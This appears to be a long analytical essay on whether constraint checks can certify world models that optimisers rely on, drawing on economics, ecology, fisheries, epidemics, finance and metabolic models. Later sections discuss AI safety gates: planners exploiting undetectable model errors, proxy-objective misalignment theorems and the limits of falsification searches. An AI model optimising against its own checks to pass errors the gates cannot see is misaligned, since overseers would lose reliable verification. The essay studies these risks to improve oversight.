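Economists could have seen this pattern in trade records without waiting for the agreement whose effects they wanted to predict, but no accounting identity would have led them to look for it. Kehoe reports finding it between every pair of countries with decent data from 1980 to 2005.

Kehoe and colleagues then tested a newer model, by Caliendo and Parro, which derives trade from differences in productivity and trade costs. Its correlations for the six NAFTA flows ranged from −0.68 to 0.54 and averaged −0.01. When Caliendo and Parro included only NAFTA's own tariff cuts, the average was −0.06. Removing the links between industries, which represent each industry's purchases from the others, changed that average to −0.05. These links make up much of the model's bookkeeping, but they did not improve its accuracy on this test.

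### The defence of trade models

Over 13 years, trade also changes for reasons that a trade model can't predict. Petroleum rose from 1.9% to 33.6% of US exports to Chile because of fracking, and mad cow disease helped push up the price of Australian beef. Kehoe and colleagues left out both flows, but other shocks remain in the data, including further trade agreements that the same countries signed. These shocks probably lowered GTAP's correlations, but they also affected the simple predictor, whose correlations still averaged 0.49.

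Fox and colleagues judged GTAP far more favourably. Its predictions for 32 changes in import shares after NAFTA had a correlation of 0.86 with the data, compared with 0.31 for the Brown-Deardorff-Stern model. A third model, of the same general type as Caliendo and Parro's, reached 0.95. These figures exclude trade between Canada and Mexico, which was about 1% of NAFTA trade and was not predicted well by any of the models.

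The two evaluations differ in several ways that could explain the gap. Fox and colleagues studied a different agreement and grouped products into eight broad industries, compared with up to 42 in Kehoe and colleagues' data. They measured shares of imports, so a boom that raised a country's imports from everywhere would cancel out. They also removed other barriers along with tariffs, using estimates of those barriers from 1999 to 2001, which no forecaster had before NAFTA. Fox and colleagues left out trade between Canada and Mexico as well, but this explains only part of the gap. Leaving it out of Kehoe and colleagues' test would raise the average for Caliendo and Parro's model from about zero to 0.27.

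It's therefore unclear how bad GTAP's predictions are. It seems able to predict which broad industries will gain a larger share of a big, closely connected market, but not the growth of narrower industries after smaller agreements. Its accounts balance in both cases, so a user can't tell from them which predictions are reliable.

The best result for this family of models comes from Spain, where a team of economists built a general equilibrium model in 1985 and 1986 to predict the effects of the tax reform that accompanied the country's entry into the European Community. Kehoe, Polo and Sancho, in *An evaluation of the performance of an applied general equilibrium model*, later compared its predictions with data for 1985 to 1987. They found that it had predicted the changes in relative prices and in the use of resources well, particularly once they added two outside shocks to the model, a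 fall in the oil price and a drought. This model had the same kind of built-in constraints as the ones that failed on NAFTA, so a safety gate based on those constraints would have passed them all.

### Ecosystem models and the no-change forecast

Conservation managers use ecosystem models to predict, for example, how removing cats from an island would affect its birds and rats. *Ecosystem models cannot predict the consequences of conservation decisions* (Lubiana Botelho, Jeynes Smith and colleagues, 2024) tested a common type of model on much simpler ecosystems, using data from 110 laboratory containers that each held three to five species of single-celled organisms. Other researchers had counted every species by video each day for 19 days.

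The model was the generalised Lotka-Volterra equation,

(1/nᵢ) dnᵢ/dt = rᵢ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼnⱼ,

where nᵢ is the abundance of species i, rᵢ is its growth rate when alone and rare, and aᵢⱼ is the effect that each individual of species j has on that growth. The equation sets the growth rate per individual, so a population that starts above zero can shrink towards zero but never pass it. Positivity is built in. (The equation contains no balance for food or energy, so this case says nothing about what such balances might have caught.)

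The model has 15 unknown parameters for three species and 35 for five. For each container, the researchers found 500 sets of parameters that fitted the counts about equally well. These fitted models often differed on basic facts, such as whether two species competed or one ate the other. Fewer than 1% of the relationships were clearly of the same type across the fitted models.

The researchers fitted the models to the first 18 days and predicted the last day. In every container, each of the 50 best-fitting models missed the true count of at least one species by more than 25%. The researchers also tried a forecast that each population would stay the same as the day before. It did about as well as the models, with a slightly smaller typical error and fewer very large errors.

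They also simulated suppressing one species, as a manager might do with a pest. In 91% of cases, fewer than 85% of the models agreed on whether another species would end up more or less abundant. Nobody carried out these interventions, so the true answers are unknown, but in those cases more than 15% of the models must be wrong about the direction of the change. Comparing many models that fit the same data therefore revealed errors that positivity could not. Removing a species from some of the containers would have shown which models were wrong.

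The study appeared in *Ecology Letters* in 2025, with "calibrated" added to its title. Woodstock and Harris (2025) soon objected, in *Ecosystem Models Can Predict the Consequences of Conservation Management Decisions*, that it had generalised from one unrealistic model. In that model, the simple Lotka-Volterra equation, a predator eats in proportion to the amount of prey, however much there is, while real predators get full and real prey hide. Woodstock and Harris pointed to more realistic models that had passed expert review and helped to set catch limits, including one for menhaden, a small fish that many larger species eat. Passing a review is weaker evidence than a record of correct predictions, though they also cite cases in which such models improved population forecasts.

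In *Calibrated Ecosystem Models Cannot Predict the Consequences of Conservation Management Decisions*, Lubiana Botelho, Jeynes‐Smith and colleagues (2025) replied that they had already tried a more nonlinear model, penalties for overfitting and another measure of fit, none of which had helped. They accepted that the equation might be wrong for these organisms and that one study cannot show how common the problem is. In *Accuracy of the Lotka-Volterra model fails in strongly coupled microbial consumer-resource systems*, Mustri, Duan and Pawar (2025) compared the equation with a more detailed model of microbes that compete for food and exchange nutrients, and found that the equation can significantly misrepresent whether a community is stable.

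### Northern cod

The cod off Newfoundland and Labrador supported one of the world's great fisheries until Canada closed it in July 1992, after the stock collapsed. Government scientists had estimated the stock with a method based entirely on a balance constraint. For each group of fish born in the same year, the number alive at the start of a year equals the number alive at the end, plus the catch, plus natural deaths. The scientists started from an estimate of how many fish were currently alive and worked backwards to estimate the numbers in earlier years.

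Suppose fishers caught 30 million fish from one such group in each of the last two years, and no fish died naturally. If 20 million are alive now, there were 50 million a year ago and 80 million two years ago. If 100 million are alive now, there were 130 million and 160 million. Both histories balance exactly, but last year's fishing took 60% of the group in the first and 23% in the second. A manager therefore cannot determine from the balance whether the fishing is sustainable.

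The scientists chose between such histories using research surveys and commercial trawlers' catch per hour. The trawlers' catch rates held up while the stock shrank, because crews were good at finding the remaining concentrations of fish. Canada aimed to take roughly a fifth of the stock each year, but by the end of the 1980s new assessments indicated that the fleet had been taking about twice that share, and scientists cut their estimate of the safe catch by more than half.

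Carl Walters and Jean-Jacques Maguire, who reviewed the collapse in 1996, concluded that relying on commercial catch rates creates a major risk of overestimating a stock. Some researchers think that natural deaths also rose sharply at the end, when the water was unusually cold. The assessments assumed a fixed natural death rate, and the equation would also have balanced if that assumption was wrong. Research surveys provided better evidence, as did inshore fishers, who complained about poor catches years before the closure.

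### Ebola in West Africa

In September 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) projected that Liberia and Sierra Leone could have 550,000 Ebola cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million including unreported ones. By that date the two countries had reported about 19,000. As a forecast of reported cases, the lower projection was almost 30 times too high.

Epidemic models of this kind move people between stages of infection, so everyone is accounted for and no stage can have a negative number of people. Even 1.4 million cases was well below the two countries' combined population of about 10 million. The constraints allowed a wide range of case counts because early growth in an epidemic is roughly exponential. Over 120 days, cases multiply by 64 if they double every 20 days, but only by 8 if they double every 40 days.

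This was only partly a failure of the model. The CDC said its projection assumed no further interventions and no change in behaviour. In the same report, it projected that the epidemic would be almost over by January if about 70% of patients were in treatment centres or other settings with a low risk of transmission, and families buried the dead safely. The model's stages added up in both scenarios, even though the epidemic was enormous in the first and nearly over in the second. Many people mistakenly treated the first scenario as a forecast. Weekly case counts from Liberia, where the epidemic began to slow that autumn, soon showed that the scenario's assumptions no longer held.

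### Mortgage securities with top ratings

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks pooled mortgages and sold claims on the payments in layers. The lowest layer took the first losses, and the top layer lost money only if many borrowers defaulted. Rating agencies gave most top layers their highest grade, AAA. Banks also pooled the riskier layers of many securities and divided those pools into layers again. The top layers of these new securities, called collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), often received AAA ratings too.

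In a toy version, there are two loans, each with a 10% chance of default and nothing recovered afterwards. The lower layer absorbs the first default and the top layer absorbs the second. The rating depends on how often both loans default:

| | Loans default independently | Loans default together |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the lower layer loses | 19% | 10% |
| Chance that the top layer loses | 1% | 10% |
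| Expected number of defaults | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The chances in each column add up to the expected number of defaults, so the losses balance whatever the overlap is. The Fréchet bounds allow the top layer's risk to range from zero to 10%. The agencies assumed too little overlap in their models, and they also underestimated how many borrowers would default once house prices fell nationwide.

Standard & Poor's had estimated a 0.12% chance that an AAA-rated CDO would default within five years. About 28% did, more than 200 times the estimate. Ordinary AAA-rated mortgage securities did much better. Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig traced the payments on mortgage securities issued up to 2008 and found that the AAA-rated ones had lost 2.3% on average by the end of 2013. The CDOs were more exposed to the mistake because pooling a second time reduced risk only if the layers in the pool failed at different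 times. Loan records from an earlier regional housing slump could have shown that defaults cluster, but much of the data on subprime loans came from years of rising house prices.

### Sums that did not add up

Identities do expose errors when the figures come from separate calculations. Kehoe and colleagues' paper on trade models contains a small example. The text gives the average correlations as 0.05 for GTAP and 0.41 for little-traded products, but the eight pairs of figures in the table average 0.00 and 0.49. A reader can tell from the arithmetic alone that something is wrong. The text also mentions six trade flows where the table has eight, so it probably describes an earlier draft.

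China's GDP should equal the sum of its provinces' GDP. For years the provinces calculated their own figures, and the national statistics bureau calculated the total separately. In 2012 the provinces' figures added up to about 57.7 trillion yuan, but the national figure was 51.9 trillion, a gap of 11%. Some of the gap could have been honest double counting, because two provinces can both count a company that operates in each. But local officials' careers depended partly on growth, and many economists suspected exaggeration. In 2017 the governor of Liaoning admitted that officials there had falsified economic data for several years. A year later, Inner Mongolia said that about 40% of the industrial output it had reported for 2016 did not exist.

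Comparing the sum of provincial GDP with the national total had shown that some figures were wrong, though not which provinces were responsible. Starting with the 2019 figures, the national bureau took over the calculation of provincial GDP and made the provincial figures consistent with the total. The new figures may well be more accurate, but because they are now made to add up, comparing their sum with the total can no longer reveal errors in them.

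## Whether optimisation selects errors the constraints miss

Planners favour actions whose outcomes a model overestimates, so a safety gate has to catch the errors in the plans they choose, which may differ from the model's errors in general. If the chosen plans mostly break constraints, a gate could be useful even when the model's typical error is undetectable. Otherwise, a gate could pass a model that is dangerous to optimise.

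A system can come to act on undetectable errors in three ways. First, a gate can discard the plans whose predictions break a constraint, leaving those whose errors are undetectable. Second, training can remove detectable error from the model and leave the rest. For example, a penalty cut one network's violations of mass conservation a hundredfold but barely changed its accuracy, and ArbitrageForecaster's forecasts became more consistent but not reliably more accurate. Third, an optimiser can choose the plan with the highest predicted payoff, whatever kind of error produced that prediction. Gates and training concentrate the remaining error in the null space. An optimiser doesn't necessarily do so, because an overestimated payoff makes a plan more likely to be chosen whether or not the error leaves a residual.

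### The best of 1,000 plans

Suppose a planner uses a model of the four-number economy to compare 1,000 policies that would all lead to the same consumption. For each policy, the model's errors in consumption, investment, government spending and income are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The planner picks the policy with the highest predicted consumption. Because true consumption is the same for every policy, this is the one whose consumption the model overestimates most. On average, the largest of 1,000 such errors is 3.24.

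The other three errors did not affect which policy was chosen, so they still average zero, and the residual of the winning policy also averages 3.24. The detectable part of the consumption error is a quarter of the residual, or 0.81, and the other 2.43 is undetectable. The search selected a policy with a large error, but it did not favour errors in the null space.

Now add a gate that passes only policies whose figures add up exactly. Almost none would, so suppose that the gate allows a tiny tolerance and the planner keeps proposing policies until 1,000 have passed. The consumption error has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 1 with the residual, whose variance is 4. Among the policies that pass, the variance of the consumption error is therefore

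1 − 1²/4 = 0.75,

and the best of the 1,000 is overrated by √0.75 × 3.24 ≈ 2.81. The gate has removed 13% of the overestimate. All of the remaining error is undetectable, so the winning policy gives no warning.

A gate looks more effective if the planner can't replace the policies it rejects. With a tolerance of 0.1, only about 40 of the original 1,000 policies would pass, and the best of those would be overrated by about 1.87. But the best of 40 policies picked at random, with no gate, would be overrated by only 2.16. Most of the improvement comes from searching fewer policies, which in practice could also exclude good ones.

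Training can have the same effect as the gate. If it removes exactly the detectable part of every error, the best of 1,000 policies is again overrated by 2.81. If the developers instead build in the identity by calculating income as the sum of the other figures, the best policy is still overrated by 3.24, and none of that error is detectable.

What a search without a gate finds depends on the payoff. The detectable share of the winner's squared error can be higher or lower than the 25% expected for a randomly chosen policy:

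| The planner maximises | Winner overrated by | Detectable share of its squared error | Overrated by, if 1,000 pass the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | 3.24 | 25% | 2.81 |
| Total spending | 5.61 | 60% | 2.81 |
| Consumption minus investment | 4.58 | 7% | 4.58 |

Overestimating total spending usually leaves a residual, so a planner rewarded for high spending tends to select detectable errors. If the planner is instead rewarded when consumption exceeds investment, it selects overestimates of consumption and underestimates of investment, which cancel in the identity. With normally distributed errors, the selected option's average error is proportional to Σc, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the errors and c is the vector of payoff weights.

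The correlations in Σ can matter even more than the payoff. If the three spending errors have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, the gate cuts the overestimate of consumption from 3.24 to 1.56, a reduction of 52%. If the only correlation is −0.8, between the errors in consumption and investment, the gate cuts the overestimate by less than 1%. The gate is therefore much more useful when a model is expected to get total spending wrong than when it is expected to divide spending wrongly.

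Assuming equal true payoffs is also unfavourable, because the planner can then select only on errors. If true payoffs vary as much as the errors do, the winner's payoff without the gate is overestimated by 2.29, but its true payoff is also 2.29 above the average policy's. With 1,000 policies passing the gate, the overestimate falls to 1.84 and the real gain rises to 2.45.

### Energy from nothing

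In metabolic models, an optimiser can exploit errors that satisfy every balance. Flux balance analysis usually looks for the fluxes that make a cell grow fastest, and growth uses up the energy carrier ATP. Some models contain a cycle of reactions that recharges ATP without consuming any food. Maximising growth favours any such cycle, because the extra ATP can support faster growth.

One of the simplest occurs in two bacterial models in a database called ModelSEED. It moves a small molecule, malate, in and out of the cell:

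- Malate leaves the cell and takes two protons with it.
- Malate comes back in with a sodium ion.
- The sodium ion leaves in exchange for one proton.

The malate and the sodium are now back where they started, but there is one more proton outside the cell. Protons that flow back in through the enzyme ATP synthase drive ATP production, so the cycle can produce ATP indefinitely. Every substance balances, but one of the transport reactions moves the wrong number of protons.

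In 2017, biologists tested 350 models from three public databases for such cycles. They cut off all nutrients and added a reaction that uses up the energy in ATP. They did the same for 13 other energy-carrying molecules and for the proton gradient, then calculated whether any of these added reactions could run. In a correct model none could, because a cell without food has no source of energy.

| Database | How people build the models | Models tested | Models that produced energy from nothing |
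|---|---|---|---|
| BiGG | Mostly by hand | 79 | 3 (4%) |
| ModelSEED | Automatically, from genomes | 195 | 185 (95%) |
| MetaNetX | Collected from several sources | 76 | 50 (66%) |
| All | | 350 | 238 (68%) |

The biologists then used a program to find the smallest set of reactions to switch off, or restrict to one direction, so that the cycles disappeared but the cell could still grow. It succeeded for 223 of the 238 models. Maximum predicted growth fell in 206 of them, typically by more than 25%. The fall is a rough estimate of how much optimisation had inflated predicted growth by using the cycles, although some of it may have come from switching off reactions that real cells can use.

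The growth calculation is not equally likely to include every error of this kind. A cycle that wastes ATP also satisfies the mass balances, and biologists have observed such cycles in real cells, but the calculation rarely includes them because wasting energy slows growth. Other impossible loops neither make nor use ATP, so they don't raise the maximum growth rate the way a free supply of ATP does. De Martino, Capuani and colleagues (2013), in *Counting and correcting thermodynamically infeasible flux cycles in genome-scale metabolic networks*, found many of these loops in the fluxes calculated for 15 types of human cell.

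This is strong evidence that optimisers exploit undetectable errors when they can. It is weak evidence that they prefer them to detectable ones, because the mass balances were built in and left no detectable errors to choose. The case also gives the optimistic view some of its best support. One extra test, which required no measurements of a living cell, exposed the fault in all 238 models. (The count can't include any cycles that the test missed.)

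After the fault was exposed, the biologists still had to locate it. The program's solution was often to remove ATP synthase, which would have stopped most of the cycles but also prevented the cell from making ATP by respiration. The biologists had to exclude that solution and search again.

The choice of test also matters. A common thermodynamic constraint requires only that energy levels can be assigned to all substances so that every reaction runs downhill. *Removing both Internal and Unrealistic Energy-Generating Cycles in Flux Balance Analysis* (Noor, 2018) explains why this excludes loops that make no ATP but not cycles that do. The constraint allows ATP to be assigned a lower energy than ADP, its discharged form, so that turning ADP back into ATP would run downhill. Excluding these cycles requires a further fact about the energy of ATP in living cells.

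Restricting one reaction at a time may not be enough either. Noor describes three reactions in the central metabolism of *E. coli* that can each run in either direction under some conditions. In one combination of directions, they turn ADP and phosphate into ATP and water with no other input. Only the combination is impossible, so thermodynamics doesn't justify forbidding either direction of any one reaction. Modellers usually avoid the problem by marking two of the three as irreversible, which could be wrong for a cell engineered to use them differently.

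### Objectives that omit something

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a theorem about incomplete objectives that may seem to show that optimisation does its damage wherever nobody is checking. They describe the world by a list of attributes that a person values. The person's utility rises continuously with each attribute, but limited resources prevent all the attributes from rising together, and each has a minimum. A robot maximises a proxy objective, which rises with some of the attributes and ignores at least one.

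If the robot's search converges, every attribute missing from its objective ends up at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could lower that attribute a little further and use the freed resources to raise one that its objective includes. One of the paper's examples is a service that recommends content, with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best outcome is 5 for each, a total of 20. If zero is the minimum, a system that maximises only revenue and engagement raises those to about 7.1 each and cuts the other two to zero, for a total of about 14.1.

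Their main theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. It assumes that, for every level of utility, the feasible states with at least that much utility form a compact set. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Fully optimising any incomplete proxy then drives utility to or below any given level, however low, provided that one of the ignored attributes can fall far enough. The converse also holds, so without compactness the result fails for some incomplete proxy.

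The proof doesn't require any error in the robot's world model, since the robot could predict every attribute correctly and still reduce the ignored ones. Applying the theorem to constraint checks would mean treating undetectable error like an ignored attribute. The comparison fails because the robot reduces the ignored attributes by taking resources from them, whereas removing the detectable part of an error in the four-number economy doesn't add to the undetectable part. A neural network with limited capacity might have to trade one kind of error for the other, but that would need separate evidence.

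Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that an incomplete proxy can be safe if the robot must leave the ignored attributes unchanged. Alternatively, people can keep updating the proxy to cover what currently matters most, which works as long as the robot doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than they can respond.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines errors in the model itself. It calls a world model exploitable if one policy, or rule for choosing actions, scores higher than another in the model but lower in reality. The main theorem covers models with finitely many states and actions. Unless such a model ranks every pair of policies correctly or rates all policies the same, it is exploitable whenever the available policies include all the small variations on at least one policy. Limiting the planner to nearly optimal policies doesn't prevent this.

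The models in this theorem predict probabilities that are never negative and always add up to 1, so satisfying those constraints doesn't prevent a model from ranking two policies wrongly. But the theorem only proves that a wrongly ranked pair exists. The difference between the two policies might be tiny, and an optimiser might never evaluate them.

A second theorem limits the size of the mistake. Suppose the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, and δ is the largest error in the probability that the model gives to any event at the next step. The model and reality can't disagree about a pair of policies by more than ε in each direction if the planning horizon, measured as the effective number of future steps that count, is at most

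H = ½ [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

If δ is 0.001 and ε is 1, which is the most a single step can earn, the safe horizon is about 33 steps. Making the model ten times more accurate extends the horizon only to 101 steps. Using the formula also requires knowing δ, which constraint checks don't reveal.

### Planners and learned world models

Recent experiments with robots and simulated agents show which errors planners exploit. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) tested planners on published neural-network models that predict a compressed description of future camera images. A standard planner, the cross-entropy method, samples 300 sequences of actions, keeps the 30 with the best predicted outcomes and samples new ones similar to those. After every round, the researchers carried out the current plan in a simulator.

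In one task, an agent had to pass through a door between two rooms. The plan's success rate rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the model predicted better and better results. Of the 122 problems the planner had solved at some point in the 30 rounds, the final plan failed 64. When two candidate plans differed in predicted cost, 85% of the difference carried over to their true costs in round 10 but only 44% in round 20, so by then the planner was choosing mostly on the basis of model error.

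The decline wasn't universal across the 13 combinations of model, task and planner. The final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the previously solved problems in seven combinations, but on no more than 8% in the other six.

Tian and colleagues traced the errors in the two-room task to the training data. For each unit of action, the agent moved two units in the images but only one in the recorded positions. The model learned from both and underestimated how far an action would move the agent, so the planner chose actions that were too large. The model's error on held-out data looked normal, presumably because those data contained the same mistake. Retraining on corrected positions raised the success rate to 82%. The images and the recorded positions should have agreed, so comparing them could have revealed the problem before training.

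The predictions were little help in identifying which plans would fail. The predicted cost distinguished failing plans from successful ones with a score of 0.51, where 0.5 is chance. Measures of how unusual the predicted future looked scored at most 0.56 on this task and 0.63 on another.

A consistency check worked much better. The researchers trained a small network to work out the planned actions from the predicted states, then penalised plans whose actions differed from the network's answer. The model predicted only one state for every five actions, so the network could recover only the sum of those five. With this penalty, the success rate after 30 rounds rose from 39% to 76%, and the final plan failed on 10% of previously solved problems, down from 52%.

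This supports the optimistic view, since comparing the model's predictions with its own inputs steered the planner away from most of the damaging errors. But the small network can be wrong too, so a mismatch is a warning rather than a violation of an exact constraint. The penalty also became part of what the planner was optimising. After 60 rounds, the success rate with the penalty had fallen to 65%, perhaps because the planner had begun to find errors that the check missed. The longer search did not lower the success rate on a task where a robot arm moved a cube.

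*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) reports a different error. When the arm tried to grasp a cube and missed, the model sometimes predicted that the cube would attach to the arm anyway. This prediction would presumably have passed a check that the scene still contained one cube, but a check that objects move only when something touches them might have caught it. The researchers retrained two models on the planner's failures, which raised success on the harder problems from 83% to 89% with one and from 67% to 85% with the other.

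A learned model can stay accurate during optimisation. *Pretrained Video Models as Differentiable Physics Simulators for Urban Wind Flows* (2026) describes five experiments in which a program adjusted urban layouts to make the wind more comfortable. The researchers compared the learned model's prediction with a detailed simulation at every step, and the two stayed close. With a second learned model, however, the predicted discomfort kept falling after the true discomfort had levelled off or begun to rise.

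A more powerful search doesn't necessarily exploit a model's errors more. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), every planner's predictions were too optimistic by about the same amount. The experiments gave no evidence that combining gradient-based search with random sampling exploited the model's errors more than sampling alone did.

### Using violations to guide a search

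The best evidence that exact constraints can help an optimiser comes from engineering. Xue, Ooi and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed Uncertainty Enables Reliable AI-driven Design*, looked for metal patterns that block or transmit chosen radio frequencies. An accurate simulation of one pattern takes between one and ten minutes, so they trained a neural network to predict the results. At each frequency it predicts four numbers, the real and imaginary parts of the transmitted wave T and the reflected wave R. Physics relates them by two exact equations:

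1 + Re(R) = Re(T) and Im(R) = Im(T).

The two equations relate four numbers, so they test half of the directions of error. The researchers had not trained the network to satisfy these equations. On 1,000 patterns the network had not seen, the rank correlation between the size of the violation and the size of the error was between 0.53 and 0.75, depending on which number they measured. Disagreement among separately trained networks gave similar correlations, but required ten networks instead of one. For the colliding copper plates, the correlation between violation and error was only 0.08.

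When an optimiser relied on the network alone, it found patterns that the network predicted would perform very well but that usually performed badly in the accurate simulation. Fewer than 10% of its runs found a good design. Xue and colleagues then alternated between searching near the best designs they had verified and searching where the network's predictions violated the equations most. In each round they ran the accurate simulation on one of the designs. More than 50% of these runs succeeded, with about a tenth of the computation needed to use the accurate simulation throughout.

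A gate would have rejected the designs with large violations, but this search moved towards them because a good design might be among those the network had misjudged. The method also depended on getting the right answer for selected designs, so the gain can't be credited to the equations alone. A government can't check its model of a new tax this way, because it has no accurate simulation to run.

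None of these experiments measured whether the errors the optimiser exploited lay mainly inside or outside the null space of a set of constraints. Xue and colleagues report correlations for randomly generated patterns, not for the ones the optimiser chose. Tian and colleagues showed that a check helped, but they did not separate the error inside the null space from the error outside it. Wang and colleagues describe a related gap in their survey. A model's confidence can be right on average but wrong for the plans a planner selects, and few of the studies they cite measure both the model's confidence in hazardous situations and the risk of the selected plans.

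The missing measurement would be straightforward wherever researchers can find out the true outcomes. They could split the errors in randomly chosen plans, and in the plans the optimiser selects, into detectable and undetectable parts, then compare the shares. Repeating this after each round of a search would show whether the detectable share falls as optimisation continues.

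## What a passed falsification search can certify

In the simplest safety gate, a model fails if a search finds an input on which it breaks a constraint, and passes if the search finds none within a fixed amount of computing time. Rejections are easy to justify, so the dispute is mostly about what a pass means. Anyone who runs a gate has to decide this without knowing how much of the error that optimisers select would break a constraint.

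### The search as an algorithm

The search needs a model f, which turns an input x (a starting situation and an action) into predictions, and a set of inputs to cover. It also needs the residuals r₁, r₂ and so on, each with a tolerance τᵢ. The score of an input is its largest residual relative to the tolerance:

J(x) = maxᵢ |rᵢ(f(x))| / τᵢ.

Any input that scores above 1 is a violation, and the algorithm tries to maximise the score:

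1. Draw some inputs at random and score them.
2. Keep the inputs with the highest scores and propose new ones near them.
3. Score the new inputs. If any of them scores above 1, stop and report it.
4. Otherwise go back to step 2 until the computing budget runs out, then report a pass.

If a model of the four-number economy has a residual of 0.2 at a tax rate of 20% and 0.5 at a tax rate of 30%, the search will try higher tax rates next. The residual for positivity can't guide the search this way, because it is zero for every prediction that isn't negative. The search can minimise the predicted quantity instead, since a predicted population of 5 is closer to a violation than one of 500.

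Engineers already run such searches on control systems to find inputs that make a system violate one of its requirements. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes several current tools, which differ mainly in how they choose the next input. One uses simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts an input with a lower score to avoid getting stuck. Others fit a fast approximate model to the results so far and search that model for promising inputs.

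A search can miss a violation that exists. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) presents a program that learns how a system behaves and then calculates inputs that should break a requirement. On one difficult requirement, it succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. At that rate, a single attempt would have a 40% chance of missing the violation, and five independent attempts would reduce that chance to about 1%.

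### When the score is zero everywhere

If a model has all the constraints built in, J(x) is zero for every input. For example, a population model might calculate next year's population by adding births and net migration to this year's and subtracting deaths. Every input scores the same, so step 2 cannot guide the search, and the search becomes random. The result is the same after a billion inputs as after one, and it would be the same even if the model predicted twice the true number of births.

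The first few inputs test whether the programmers implemented the constraint correctly, and further inputs add practically nothing. If the programmers had subtracted migration instead of adding it, the residual would show the mistake almost immediately.

A proof that no input scores above 1 would rule out violations that a search might have missed, but it wouldn't detect any error in the null space either. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from Level 0 to Level 10. They place an automated search that chooses new tests based on earlier responses at Level 4, and they think strong guarantees need at least Level 8, where the verifier can calculate how much of the input space it hasn't covered. They designed the scale for checking an AI system against a safety specification, but one could also use it for checking a world model against constraints. A model with built-in constraints could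 then easily reach the top level even if its predictions were badly wrong, because the proof is short and covers every input.

### 3,000 tests without a failure

Passing random tests puts an upper limit on how often a model violates its constraints, which passing a directed search does not. Suppose testers draw 3,000 inputs at random from the situations in which a system will use the model, and the predictions satisfy every constraint each time. If the true rate of violations were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 0.1%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that violations occur on fewer than about 0.1% of such inputs. At that confidence level, the limit is about 3 divided by the number of tests.

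Showing that a failure rate is very low takes a lot of testing. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles without needing its test driver to intervene, which suggests that it probably fails less than once per million miles. A vehicle that failed exactly that often would still have a 37% chance of driving a million miles without a failure, so 95% confidence would require three million failure-free miles. Dalrymple and colleagues add that the inference could become invalid if people began to drive more aggressively around autonomous vehicles.

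The 0.1% limit applies only to detectable failures. A model whose errors all lie in the null space can be wrong on every input and still pass all 3,000 tests.

The limit also doesn't apply to inputs that a planner chooses. If 0.1% of plans break a constraint, a planner that compares 1,000 of them will come across one on average, and will tend to choose it if the violation makes the plan look better. A directed search is more likely than random sampling to find these cases, but its inputs aren't a random sample, so the formula doesn't apply to its results. Testers who want both a limit on the average rate and a good chance of finding rare failures need to use both random sampling and a directed search.

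### The chance that a flaw remains

The person relying on a gate usually wants to know how likely it is that a model that passed is flawed. Suppose 100 of 200 models are flawed, a share s of the flawed models have only undetectable flaws, and the search catches all the others. The 100 sound models pass, and so do 100s flawed ones. The chance that a model that passed is flawed is therefore

100s / (100 + 100s) = s / (1 + s).

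| Share of flawed models that pass, s | Chance of a flaw after a pass, if half of all models are flawed | Chance of a flaw after a pass, if 90% are flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (built-in constraints) | 50% | 90% |
| 96.5% | 49% | 90% |
| 50% | 33% | 82% |
| 20% | 17% | 64% |
| 1% | 1% | 8% |

The last column isn't far-fetched. In the ModelSEED database, 95% of the metabolic models could produce energy from nothing.

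In the 57-sector trade table, 96.5% of directions are untested, but using that figure as s requires a strong assumption. The two are equal if every flawed model has a single flaw, equally likely to lie in any of 3,249 perpendicular directions, 113 of them detectable. If the errors were instead spread at random over the whole table, almost every flawed model would break some total, and with a tight tolerance s would be close to zero. If the developers had adjusted the table to match the totals, s would be 100%. So the value of a pass depends on how the model came to satisfy the constraints, which can't be determined from the search result.

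The search can also miss detectable flaws. If s is 20% and the search catches only 60% of detectable flaws, the chance of a flaw after a pass rises from 17% to 34%.

Combining checks can help a great deal if their misses are independent. Two checks that each miss 20% of flawed models would then together miss 4%, and a model that passed both would have just under a 4% chance of being flawed. If both checks miss the same models, the second adds nothing. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same point about redundant safety components, whose failure rates multiply only if they fail independently. Accounting checks are unlikely to miss independently, because a trade model that misjudges how readily buyers switch between countries will pass all of them.

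### Severe tests

These probabilities require a guess about how many models are flawed to begin with. The philosopher Deborah Mayo's account of evidence, developed most fully in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), does not require one. Mayo argues that passing a test supports a claim only if the test is severe, meaning that it would probably have given a worse result had the claim been false.

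The same result can be a severe test of one claim and a poor test of another. Suppose a model calculates consumption, investment, government spending and income separately, and the three kinds of spending add up to income for all 3,000 randomly chosen policies. This is a severe test of the claim that they add up for at least 99% of policies. If that claim were false, the model would have had less than a one in a trillion chance of passing. The result is a poor test of the claim that the consumption forecasts are accurate, because a model that gets total spending and income right but divides spending wrongly would also have passed.

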